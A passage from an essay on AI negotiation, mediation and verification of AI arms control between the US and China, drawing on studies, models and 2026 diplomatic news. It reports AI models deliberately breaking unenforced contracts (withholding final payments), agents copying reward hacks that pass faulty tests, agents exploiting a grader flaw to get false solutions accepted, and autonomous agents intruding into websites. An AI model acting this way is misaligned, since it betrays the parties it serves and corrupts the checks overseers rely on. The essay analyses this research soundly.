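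Some boards also contain a small version of the commitment problem. If one player controls both tiles next to the goal, it can secure its own crossing and then refuse to pay for its partner's last steps. Players in this position broke 30% of their promises, and 21% when they would receive points if their partner finished. Paying a state when its rival succeeds might have a similar effect, but only if someone could guarantee the payment.

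### Keeping a contract that nobody enforces

In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja and Zimmermann (2026) tested more capable models and removed the enforcer. In their ContractSim, a customer and a caterer negotiate over regular deliveries of pizza, pasta and soup, then carry out the contract over 11 weeks of alternating payment and production. Ingredients can rise in price, spoil or fail to arrive, and only the caterer sees this. The players were Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol.

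The models agreed on a contract in 159 of 162 negotiations. When supplies were predictable or only slightly uncertain, every pairing of models negotiated contracts that on average left both sides better off than no deal. In the two environments with high uncertainty, only three of the nine pairings managed this in one, and seven in the other. A simple program that opened with high demands and gradually conceded generally found better deals than the models did, and its advantage grew with uncertainty.

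None of the models' contracts included remedies for when something went wrong, such as carrying a missed delivery over to the next week or reducing the next payment. An arms treaty drafted this way would have no agreed response if a flood delayed the dismantling of a missile base. The other side would have to decide for itself whether the delay was bad luck or cheating.

Sajja and Zimmermann tested whether models keep contracts by giving them 180 ready-made ones and a programmed partner that honoured its side until it saw a violation. The share of games in which the model broke the contract first ranged from 16% for Gemini as supplier to 90% for GPT-5.6 Sol as customer. Sol typically withheld the last payment once it had received all the goods. A programmed supplier that always tried to comply broke 2.8% of its contracts through bad luck.

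In a preliminary analysis of the models' written reasoning, 94% of violations by customers and 56% of those by suppliers were intentional. Making contracts easier to fulfil didn't reduce the rate of violations. When a partner broke the contract first, the models nearly always protected themselves by ending their cooperation, though Claude lost some money as a supplier before it did so.

The prompts behind these results simply told the models to maximise their own payoff, and nothing in the game punished a player for keeping the last payment, so a delegate that broke the contract was following its instructions. The extra profit from doing so was small. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with 366 on average, compared with 344 for a programmed customer that kept its contracts.

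A customer that made no deal would have kept its starting budget of 200, so an honestly kept contract was worth about 144 to it. If breaking one contract meant losing the next, a customer would do better to pay in full whenever it saw more than about a 15% chance of another contract like the first. States usually expect to deal with each other again, and they rely on that expectation for much of the enforcement a court would otherwise provide.

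When Sajja and Zimmermann told the models not to break a contract first, or that the parties would meet again, the rate of broken contracts fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but suppliers lost a good deal of profit. Even these lower rates would be worrying in a delegate that handled many agreements. If each contract has an independent 2.8% risk of being broken, a delegate has about a 75% chance of keeping ten in a row. At 13.1%, the chance is about 25%.

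Between states, the prospect of future dealings would be a more convincing remedy than an instruction to keep a treaty. A government can change the instruction at any time, as Dai noticed, while both sides can see the prospect of future dealings for themselves. But Sajja and Zimmermann only described that prospect in a prompt, so they tested how models respond to being told about the future, not how they behave over a long relationship.

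The prospect of future dealings also gives less reason to keep an agreement near the end of a relationship, as in Chupilkin's games with a known last period. A state about to gain a decisive advantage is in a similar position to the customer who has received all the pizza, since it may have little more to gain from the other side's cooperation.

### Cheating among many delegates

A treaty of any size would need many AI agents on each side to read satellite images, check factory records and write reports. They would probably share their work, so cheating could spread from one agent to another, which tests of one or two models can't detect. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to see whether this happens.

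Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests that checked its code was wrong, so every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade using tricks to pass the faulty test and invited agents to stop and report the fault. In the first experiments, which used a single OpenAI model, 7% of agents working alone cheated. When agents could see that a teammate had cheated and the system had accepted the result, 94% cheated.

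Agents often copied a cheat even after it had been caught. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but a third of the agents who then saw the cheat in the shared record still cheated. In another, copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater. Warnings from honest teammates worked well if they came early. After one warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record contained no verdict on the cheat, compared with 82% when it showed the cheat as accepted.

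If treaty inspectors behaved the same way, one inspector who found an easy way to certify a site could spoil the reports of many others. It would be safer for inspectors to work separately and not see each other's reports until someone had checked them. Vaid suggests that removing rejected cheats from the shared record might help, but nobody has tested this yet.

How far cheating spread depended heavily on the task and the model. In networks of 256 agents, the share who cheated on one problem rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds, but on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Some of the copying may have happened because honest code could not pass and a teammate's cheat showed the others something that worked. Treaty inspectors would often face a similar temptation, because an honest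 report that a site can't be verified is less welcome than a clean one.

Cheating has also spread on harder tasks, without a researcher planting it. Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked together on 71 open problems. After they had correctly solved 37, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. Within 27 minutes, a way to exploit the flaw had spread through the agents' shared library, and they had used it to get false solutions to the other 34 accepted. Some agents were reluctant at first but gave in to competitive pressure, as states often do in an arms race.

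### AI as a mediator

Mediation asks less of an AI system, because a mediator only has to help other people agree and doesn't have to keep the agreement itself. The results are correspondingly better. Most of this work starts from a 2024 experiment by Google DeepMind researchers with a system they called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Some of the same researchers explain how it works in Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*

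The members of a small group each write a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts a set of statements (32, for example) that the whole group might accept, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses the predicted rankings as votes in a simulated election and shows the group the winning statements. The members then criticise the one they prefer, and the system revises it using the same process.

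About 5,700 people in the UK took part, according to The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine*. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and Tessler and colleagues report that the groups ended up less divided than they began. The 56% preference is modest, and the machine's bigger advantage may be speed, since it took seconds while the human mediators took minutes.

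Unlike a government that accepts a border and so gives up land, a participant who endorses a statement about the voting age gives up nothing. The simulated election would also be little use for dividing a prize between two states, because if they rank the possible divisions in opposite orders, every pair of options ties at one vote each. The method finds common ground where opinions already overlap, but it can't be used to decide how much each side deserves.

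In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), 164 people played an online seller in a dispute with a buyer over a basketball shirt, a refund and two hostile reviews. They could earn a bonus for a good settlement. Some had an AI mediator, some had a human one, and some had none. The AI mediators were significantly better than the human ones at reducing negative emotion, and they suggested more trade-offs. They may also have helped the two sides find more of the available joint gains, but the evidence for this was only marginally significant.

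The human mediators were crowd workers, not professionals, and the angry buyer was an AI. Both the human and AI mediators could also see each side's stated top priorities. Governments often hide their priorities, so an AI mediator between states would first have to persuade them to confide in it.

Researchers have tried similar tools during a war. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes work with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders from civil society groups between April and July 2024. Participants wrote statements and voted on each other's, and the researchers used software to find those with strong support on every side. One measure scored each statement by its support in the group that liked it least, so a statement with 95% support among Israelis and 60% among Palestinians would score 60. A language model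 then turned the most promising statements into polished drafts, which experts reviewed before a final vote.

The process produced ten joint statements, including five to world leaders, each with at least 84% support on every side. This is impressive at such a time, but the participants were already devoted to peace work, and none of them could commit a government or an armed group. Konya and colleagues describe the project as a case study, not research. They had little opportunity to run controlled comparisons, so they can't say how much the AI added beyond what a good human facilitator would have achieved.

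*Habermolt* (2026) proposes that AI representatives deliberate in place of their users, because current systems still require participants to read, write and keep coming back. This would let far more people take part, but the representatives might agree on things their users would not. Similarly, AI systems negotiating a treaty for two governments could agree to terms that those governments would not have accepted but would have to honour.

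### Trials in diplomacy

Governments and peace organisations have so far used AI mainly to prepare for talks. The United Nations has run more than 60 online dialogues on the platform that Konya and colleagues used, including one during ceasefire negotiations in Libya. Mediators learn from these dialogues what large numbers of people want, but the parties still do the bargaining. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, has built a simulator that draws on 374 past peace agreements. According to UNIAN's *Моделі ШІ можуть допомогти Україні та РФ укласти мирну угоду*, the simulator drafts a deal from a user's priorities and estimates how acceptable each term would be to the main parties.

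Past agreements may be poor models for new ones, since many of them failed. In 2024 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (TBIJ) looked at Akord.ai, a chatbot that gives advice on peace in Sudan. Jonas Horner, who has worked on Sudanese peace talks, told TBIJ that such a chatbot tends to recommend approaches that have already failed, without explaining much about why they did. He described the talks as "anthropological, social … pure power calculations" and didn't think the underlying problem was technical. Better drafting would not help if one side expected to gain more by fighting on.

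AI can also make a negotiator a tougher opponent. In November 2026 Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian envoy who negotiates with the United States over Ukraine, said that Russian models could draft a diplomatic agreement and revise it to better reflect Russia's position. Gândul's *Emisarul de pace al lui Putin, Kirill Dmitriev, mizează pe inteligența artificială* notes that he didn't say whether he had used them in the Ukraine talks. According to Obozrevatel's *Важный инструмент*, he also warned that leaving everything to AI would be very dangerous for the world. If both sides use AI this way, each will have better arguments for its own draft, but the drafts may be no closer to each other.

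Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, has built what he calls a second brain for diplomacy, a searchable store of speeches and transcripts. Investor.bg's *АІ може да анализира кризи, но не можа да договаря мир* quotes his view that people can delegate work but not responsibility. Professional mediators mostly agree. In *AI and the Future of Mediation*, Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds drew on a workshop with more than 45 mediators and technologists and concluded that AI should support mediators instead of replacing them. They recommend starting with a narrow pilot. Mediators may be biased because their jobs are at stake, but they also know how a leaked confidence can damage a peace process.

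In 2025 the Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), which advises on peace negotiations, asked six chatbots for advice on three real cases from Mexico, Sudan and Syria. Its researchers scored the answers on ten aspects of good practice, and the average was about 27 out of 100. IFIT repeated the test a year later, and *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (2026) reports an average of 37. ChatGPT scored highest with 47, below the pass mark of 50.

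### Faults that better models may not fix

Some of these shortcomings look temporary. The chatbots lost many marks in 2025 because they gave advice without first asking about the situation or the user's aims. IFIT's *Improving AI Conflict Resolution Capacities* (2025) describes a second test that added a short instruction to follow basic professional practice. The average score for checking the context rose from 0.18 to 4.65 out of 10, and the score for discussing risks rose from 2.19 to 5.80. These gains overstate the improvement because the instruction was based on the marking scheme. Still, if a few sentences of instruction can reduce a fault this much, it is probably not a fundamental limit of the technology.

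The models' difficulty with drafting contracts for uncertain conditions may be harder to fix. When Sajja and Zimmermann encouraged their models to add clauses for unexpected events, the models did so, but the contracts became hardly any easier to keep. The models could write such clauses but couldn't identify which ones they needed. Better planning could eventually solve this. A simple program already finds better deals under the same uncertainty, so the task is possible.

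The large differences between models also suggest that training matters, but governments can't yet use them to decide which supplier to trust. A model's good record in one setting is weak evidence of how it will behave in another, or of how the supplier's next version will behave. Gemini gave the best advice in IFIT's first test and nearly the worst in the second. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat in Vaid's experiments, but in another study that Vaid cites, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

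Deliberate violations are a different problem because greater skill won't remove them. A more capable AI customer would be better at noticing when it could safely withhold the last payment. Whether it did so would depend on its training and its owner's instructions. Two governments could each buy an AI system that keeps every promise it is instructed to keep, and still not know how the other's system was instructed.

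## What governments have agreed and what they can check

Governments were agreeing to limit their weapons long before anyone proposed delegating this to AI, and they have recently begun to discuss limits on AI itself. Their conduct is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on the rules of a simulated game. The record is fullest for nuclear weapons, where two governments that deeply distrusted each other agreed on limits they could check.

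### What nuclear inspectors counted

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the START treaty in 1991, and New START later replaced it. Under both treaties, the two sides exchanged lists of their missiles, bombers and bases, watched each other by satellite, and sent inspectors at short notice to check the lists. At a missile base, inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, which were covered to hide their design. Each side learned how many weapons the other had, but very little about how to build or destroy them.

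Nuclear arms inspectors didn't need to catch every violation. Under New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, 50 hidden ones would have added about 3%, far too few to let either side escape retaliation. An American assessment from 1989, written during the START negotiations, distinguished between collecting information, judging whether any cheating would matter strategically, and having time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) draws on this assessment to discuss AI.

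Even this system was fragile. On-site inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, so the treaty ran without them for almost six years until it expired in February 2026.

Agreements like START are also rare. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that inspections have to reveal enough to show that a state is keeping its promise, but not so much that the state becomes easier to attack. Often no level of inspection does both. Suppose a government will sign only if it can inspect at least 60% of its rival's military sites, but the rival believes that opening more than 40% would help an attacker work out where to strike. The two may be unable to agree on a treaty even if both want the limits.

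Nuclear missiles are unusually easy to inspect without making them easier to attack. Satellites already show where the silos are, so a visit reveals little more about where to aim. A submarine's crew can open its hatches in port so inspectors can count the missiles, then return to sea, where the submarine is hard to find.

### Why AI is harder to inspect

A nuclear missile has no civilian use, but a data centre that answers customers' questions could train a military model later the same day. The same model might write advertisements for one user and plan air raids for another. Inspectors checking a treaty that limited only military AI would have to see what the chips were doing, which would expose the secrets each side most wants to keep. A treaty that limited all advanced AI would be easier to check but would restrict a large part of both economies.

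AI secrets are also easy for inspectors to take home. An inspector who read a laboratory's training code might learn the method that gave it the lead, whereas knowing how many warheads a rival has does not teach anyone how to build one. Companies as well as militaries would therefore worry about Coe and Vaynman's trade-off.

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that AI is harder to control than the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons that states have managed to limit, on all eight dimensions he compares: strategic value, how far civilian and military uses can be separated, verification, the reputational cost of breaking an agreement, barriers to entry, the availability of substitutes, the time scale, and how closely economic and military motives coincide. He describes verification as impossible for AI.

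Some of the eight bad scores overlap as reasons for pessimism. For example, civilian and military uses are hard to separate for much the same reason that economic and military motives coincide. Low barriers to entry are a problem for a treaty on small models, which almost anyone can run, but the most advanced systems need huge data centres, whose chips mostly come from one Taiwanese company. Dasdan also compares AI only with successes, so it is hard to tell which of the eight dimensions made the difference.

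His main recent evidence is the drone war between Russia and Ukraine. Both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, while diplomats elsewhere discussed limits on such weapons. This shows how quickly armies adopt a useful weapon during a war. It is much weaker evidence about whether countries at peace could agree to hold back, since countries at war rarely agree to limit their weapons, whatever the technology.

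Gan argues that agreement on AI should be easier because rivals cooperate more readily when there are few of them and they share a large stake. A pause between the two leading AI powers would meet both conditions. By contrast, the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, needed nearly every country in the world.

### Proposals for a verified slowdown

AI 2040 "Plan A", published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, is the most detailed plan for such a pause. As Gan describes it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause development in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts, and resume it in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, developers train models only in audited facilities, and research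 is open to scrutiny.

Counting chips is the part most like START, because chips are physical objects and the large data centres that hold them are hard to hide. But inspectors would have to count accurately, because a small error would matter more than 50 extra warheads did. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so a secret project with a tenth of the usual computing power would still move at nearly a third of the usual speed.

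Even if inspectors found all the chips, they would still need to know what the chips were doing. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* develops a proposal to build tamper-resistant parts into AI chips so that a country could prove the chips were following agreed rules without revealing everything they computed. If this worked, it would ease Coe and Vaynman's trade-off in much the same way as the covers over the warheads. But older chips would lack the parts, and a government would have to trust that a rival's factory had not added a way to bypass them.

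Open research would be the hardest of Plan A's terms to check. A few good researchers could find a better training method without using a large data centre, and an agreement could hardly require them to report every idea. In a 2023 study of nuclear verification and AI treaties, which Gan summarises, Baker stresses that the rules would need updating as the technology changed. For example, a cap on the size of training runs would achieve less each year if better methods let smaller runs produce the same result.

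Dasdan's word "impossible" is therefore too strong for large training runs, which inspectors could probably detect with enough access, but it is about right for new ideas and for how an army uses a model it already has.

Slowing down without a foreign agreement would avoid these problems, but a government that restrains its own companies may lose the lead to a foreign programme. Gan attributes this objection to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Anyone who takes it seriously will want verification to detect a rival's broken promise while there is still time to respond.

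Gan's model partly supports the objection. In one version, a domestic limit on monthly risk lowers the chance of a catastrophe caused by the leading country's own AI from 75% to 65%. But the limit slows the leader most near the end, when the systems are most dangerous, and gives its less careful rival time to catch up. The chance of a catastrophe caused by either country rises from 80% to 97%.

If both countries pause for a year and continue their safety research, that chance falls from 80% to 27%. A two-year pause lowers it to 7%, but only if the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from both programmes. If the second country independently reaches the same point, the chance is 79%, so almost all the benefit of the longer pause depends on what happens after it.

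### How more chips shorten an agreement

Verification may be affordable when a pause begins but become too expensive later. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. Both double their computing power every six months. The follower advances by doing its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas, which account for 81% of its initial progress. If the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of ideas to pick up, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

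Suppose both countries agree to stop improving their AI models for three years. The gap between the models stays the same, but both countries keep adding chips. If the trailing country secretly restarts its programme after one year, it has more chips than when the pause began and could catch up in 8.6 months, or in 5.7 months if it restarts after two years. The leading country has to discover the secret project and restart its own within that time.

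Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if its rival finds out too late. If the rival finds out in time, it resumes racing and both get 1.0. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32%, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is roughly 2.5.

As the time available shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep a 32% chance of discovery, and faster inspection costs more.

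| Months into the pause | Months a secret project needs to catch up | Average months inspectors can take to find it | Value of the agreement after paying for inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0 to each country, so by month 24 both would rather race than keep up the inspections needed to make sure the other complies. They begin to prefer racing at 18.9 months.

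The date depends heavily on the assumptions. If inspection costs half as much, the agreement can last until month 31.8, when too little of the planned pause remains for a secret project to catch up. If inspection costs twice as much, the agreement never starts. The limit falls to 10.9 months if either a country needs two months to restart its programme or computing power doubles every three months instead of six. An agreement that also requires the follower to match the leader's safety research could last until month 25.5, because cooperation would then be worth more to both.

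Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of inspection for illustration, so none of these dates is a forecast. The more reliable lesson is that a rival can become more dangerous during a pause even if its AI has not visibly improved. The theory of preventive war usually concerns shifts in power that both sides can see coming, but this shift could build up unseen.

In the model, time runs out because both countries keep adding chips. If they also agreed to stop increasing their computing power, a secret project begun in the third year would be no faster than one begun on the first day. Inspectors could check compliance by watching the few factories that make advanced chips. But hospitals, banks and every other user would have to manage with the chips they already had, which governments would find much harder to accept than a limit on missiles. Without such a cap, Plan A's five-year pause would need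 much cheaper inspection, or much larger gains from cooperation, than Gan's main example allows.

A 32% chance of discovery is also a low standard. It makes cheating unprofitable on average in the model, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that success rate to 10% would take about six times as much inspection, and neither country would pay for it. At the start of the pause, the most inspection that both would pay for gives a 49% chance of discovery in time. A government that saw a rival's breakthrough as a threat to its survival would probably not accept so low a chance.

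Other assumptions make the model too optimistic or too pessimistic. Gan counts the resources that inspections use but leaves out Coe and Vaynman's concern that inspections could make a country less secure, which would shorten any agreement. He also treats being overtaken during the pause as decisive. In his simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the leader's frozen programme, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level of AI first, so there would be little reason to cheat if only the final result mattered.

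An agreement between near equals is harder. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months. At Gan's standard cost of inspection, no agreement between them would hold, even at the start. If inspection cost half as much, an agreement could at least hold at the start.

Fear of AI doesn't reliably make an agreement hold either. When Gan replaces his mild assumptions with an 80% chance of catastrophe in a race, the leader would rather let a cheating rival go ahead than restart and make the danger worse, so its threat to respond is empty. Under these assumptions, an agreement works only from about month 6 to month 10, when safety research has made a race survivable and there is still enough time to respond.

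### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have not agreed to anything on AI that comes close to these plans. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The two governments probably gave up little by agreeing to this, since so few people want a machine to make that decision.

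President Trump visited China in May 2026, and the Chinese foreign ministry then confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). The first round took place in New York on 20 September, during trade talks between Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions the dialogue in one sentence at the end of a report on trade. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying it was part of the trade consultations. Trade officials rather than military ones are therefore in charge of the AI talks.

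Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week and agreed to continue the dialogue and open a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry still called it AI in its account, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

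An incident channel could help a government explain an unintended intrusion by an AI agent. OpenAI has acknowledged that its autonomous agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, asked how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that a similar intrusion into its infrastructure was not a deliberate attack. A quick warning might help, especially if it came before the victim noticed the intrusion. But a government that had attacked deliberately could use the same channel to claim it was an accident, so the victim would still need evidence.

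The two governments have not explained how the channel will work. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other. An AI incident is harder to define and recognise than a missile launch was during the Cold War. It might be a stolen model, a cyberattack or a stock market crash, and the victim may not know for weeks that AI was involved.

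The White House has also limited how far the talks can go. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). That seems to rule out an international inspectorate, but the two countries could still inspect each other, as they would under Plan A.

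In November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, as Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported. Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese magazine Caixin, proposed that they next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Each government could enforce such rules on its own companies without letting foreign inspectors in. But the rules would do little to reassure a government that feared its rival was secretly building systems it never intended to release.

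The US and Chinese militaries made quieter progress. *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (Global Times, 2026) reports that their working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and that their officers met again in Shanghai later that month to review the rules for encounters between ships and aircraft. Rules like these need little outside verification, because a crew can see whether the other ship came too close.

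### The promise to keep humans involved

The unwritten understanding on human involvement that Bessent announced in November came out of a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on the 19th. Bessent said it also means that AI should not act on its own in major military operations. The Chinese accounts are vaguer. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) quotes Xi as saying that AI should always remain under human control, and Centrum.cz notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems.

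The understanding covers much more than the nuclear promise of 2024, but Bessent did not say what counts as involvement. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm every strike. These requirements are very different in practice. Ukraine's Avengers system flags about 12,000 targets a week. One officer reviewing them all around the clock would have about 50 seconds for each, and so would be involved but have little control.

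Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its opponents. He warned that unless governments define which decisions must stay with people, commanders under pressure may come to rely on whatever the AI recommends.

*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. It would be very hard to check. A missile launch looks the same from outside whether a person or a machine chose it, and either government could produce an officer who claimed to have approved it. Inspectors would need access to the command system itself, which an army is very unlikely to show a rival. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, there may be no acceptable level of inspection for this promise.

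A promise to keep weapons under human control can be useful even if nobody monitors it. Generals usually want to control their own weapons, so both sides have reasons to keep the promise. But because each side would mostly have done so anyway, keeping it is little evidence that they can make sacrifices for an agreement. A war in which waiting for human approval made one side too slow would be a harder test.

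The next round of the AI dialogue was due the same month. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November and were preparing it through the trade talks. It is unclear whether the round took place.

### Chip limits in the same month

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. The Straits Times reported that the new rules also covered data centres in other countries, where Chinese companies had been able to rent computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, but the summit went ahead.

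At a press conference after the summit, Trump announced "joint guardrails" with China and said that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). A leader who believes that has little reason to accept limits that might make him lose the race. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested to The Straits Times that Trump is more willing to talk because he is confident in the American lead. But Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

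Chip limits can help or hurt the prospects of a later agreement. In Gan's model, slowing the follower's own research by 10% adds about 0.6 months to the time it needs to catch up, which gives the leader slightly longer to respond to cheating. But if the limits convince China that America would probably do better in a race, Gan's assumptions imply that China has less to gain from a pause that leaves it behind and more reason to cheat. In the model, raising the leader's expected share of control after a race from 50% to 55% shortens the longest possible agreement from 18.9 months to 10.8.

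The restrictions may also make a future count of chips more difficult. American companies and regulators have records of the H200 chips licensed for sale to China, but Bessent says that Chinese buyers have ordered few of them because China is trying to develop its own chips. An American inspector would know much less about those. An inspector who counted every chip in China would also miss any that Chinese companies were renting in a third country, so a treaty between two governments might need the cooperation of several more.

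### Rules for autonomous weapons

On 21 November, two days after the Shenzhen meeting, a much larger group of governments agreed at a UN arms conference in Geneva to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). They had been discussing the subject for 13 years. Experts now have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, while Russia has resisted binding rules.

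Fifteen years from first discussion to a draft would be slow for any weapon, especially one that armies already use. Negotiating with many governments also makes it more likely than in a bilateral deal that at least one will insist on weaker terms. Still, even a nonbinding text would give Washington and Beijing a written definition of human control, which they currently lack.

Meanwhile, the American military is preparing to use more autonomous weapons. Frudd reports that in September Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. DefenseScoop reported in December that an internal memo sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to start operating, which is before the Geneva experts are due to finish.

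The new command doesn't necessarily break the Shenzhen understanding, because a person could still approve its major operations. But it will build equipment, training and careers around machines that act quickly, which would make a strict rule on human approval harder to adopt later. Congress could write such a rule into American law, which would be a more convincing signal to China than a television interview. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human responsibility and skills in warfare, but Congress has not passed them.

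### How far the record favours either side

Optimists can point out that rivals have begun to manage AI with familiar diplomatic tools while still racing to develop it. A hotline, regular talks and rules for encounters at sea all have Cold War precedents, and nothing in the talks so far has required a new kind of diplomacy. This is modest evidence against the view that coordination over AI is fundamentally different from what states have done before.

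The 2026 understandings are weaker evidence that coordination will succeed, because governments that couldn't manage anything difficult would probably still agree to talk. Suppose that governments capable of a serious agreement would reach something like these understandings 90% of the time, and governments incapable of one would do so 70% of the time. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should now put the chance that the governments are capable at only 56%. These numbers are invented, but promises that are easy to make can't move the estimate far, whatever numbers one chooses.

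The pessimists' best evidence is that the United States and China have not agreed to limit how capable their AI becomes or to allow any inspections. The obstacles are at least partly specific to AI, since inspectors would have to tell military systems from civilian ones, which START's inspectors never had to do with missiles. But governments haven't yet tried to overcome these obstacles. They have not asked for declarations of computing power or for a visit to a single data centre, so nobody knows how much access either country would allow.

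The timing is more worrying. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and signed their first limits on strategic weapons nine years later, in 1972. If an AI incident channel set up in 2026 led to verified limits at the same pace, the limits would arrive in 2035. Plan A's pause is supposed to begin that year, but it depends on an agreement in 2029. Nine years is also longer than Christiano's best guess for the last stretch before AI makes human labour obsolete.
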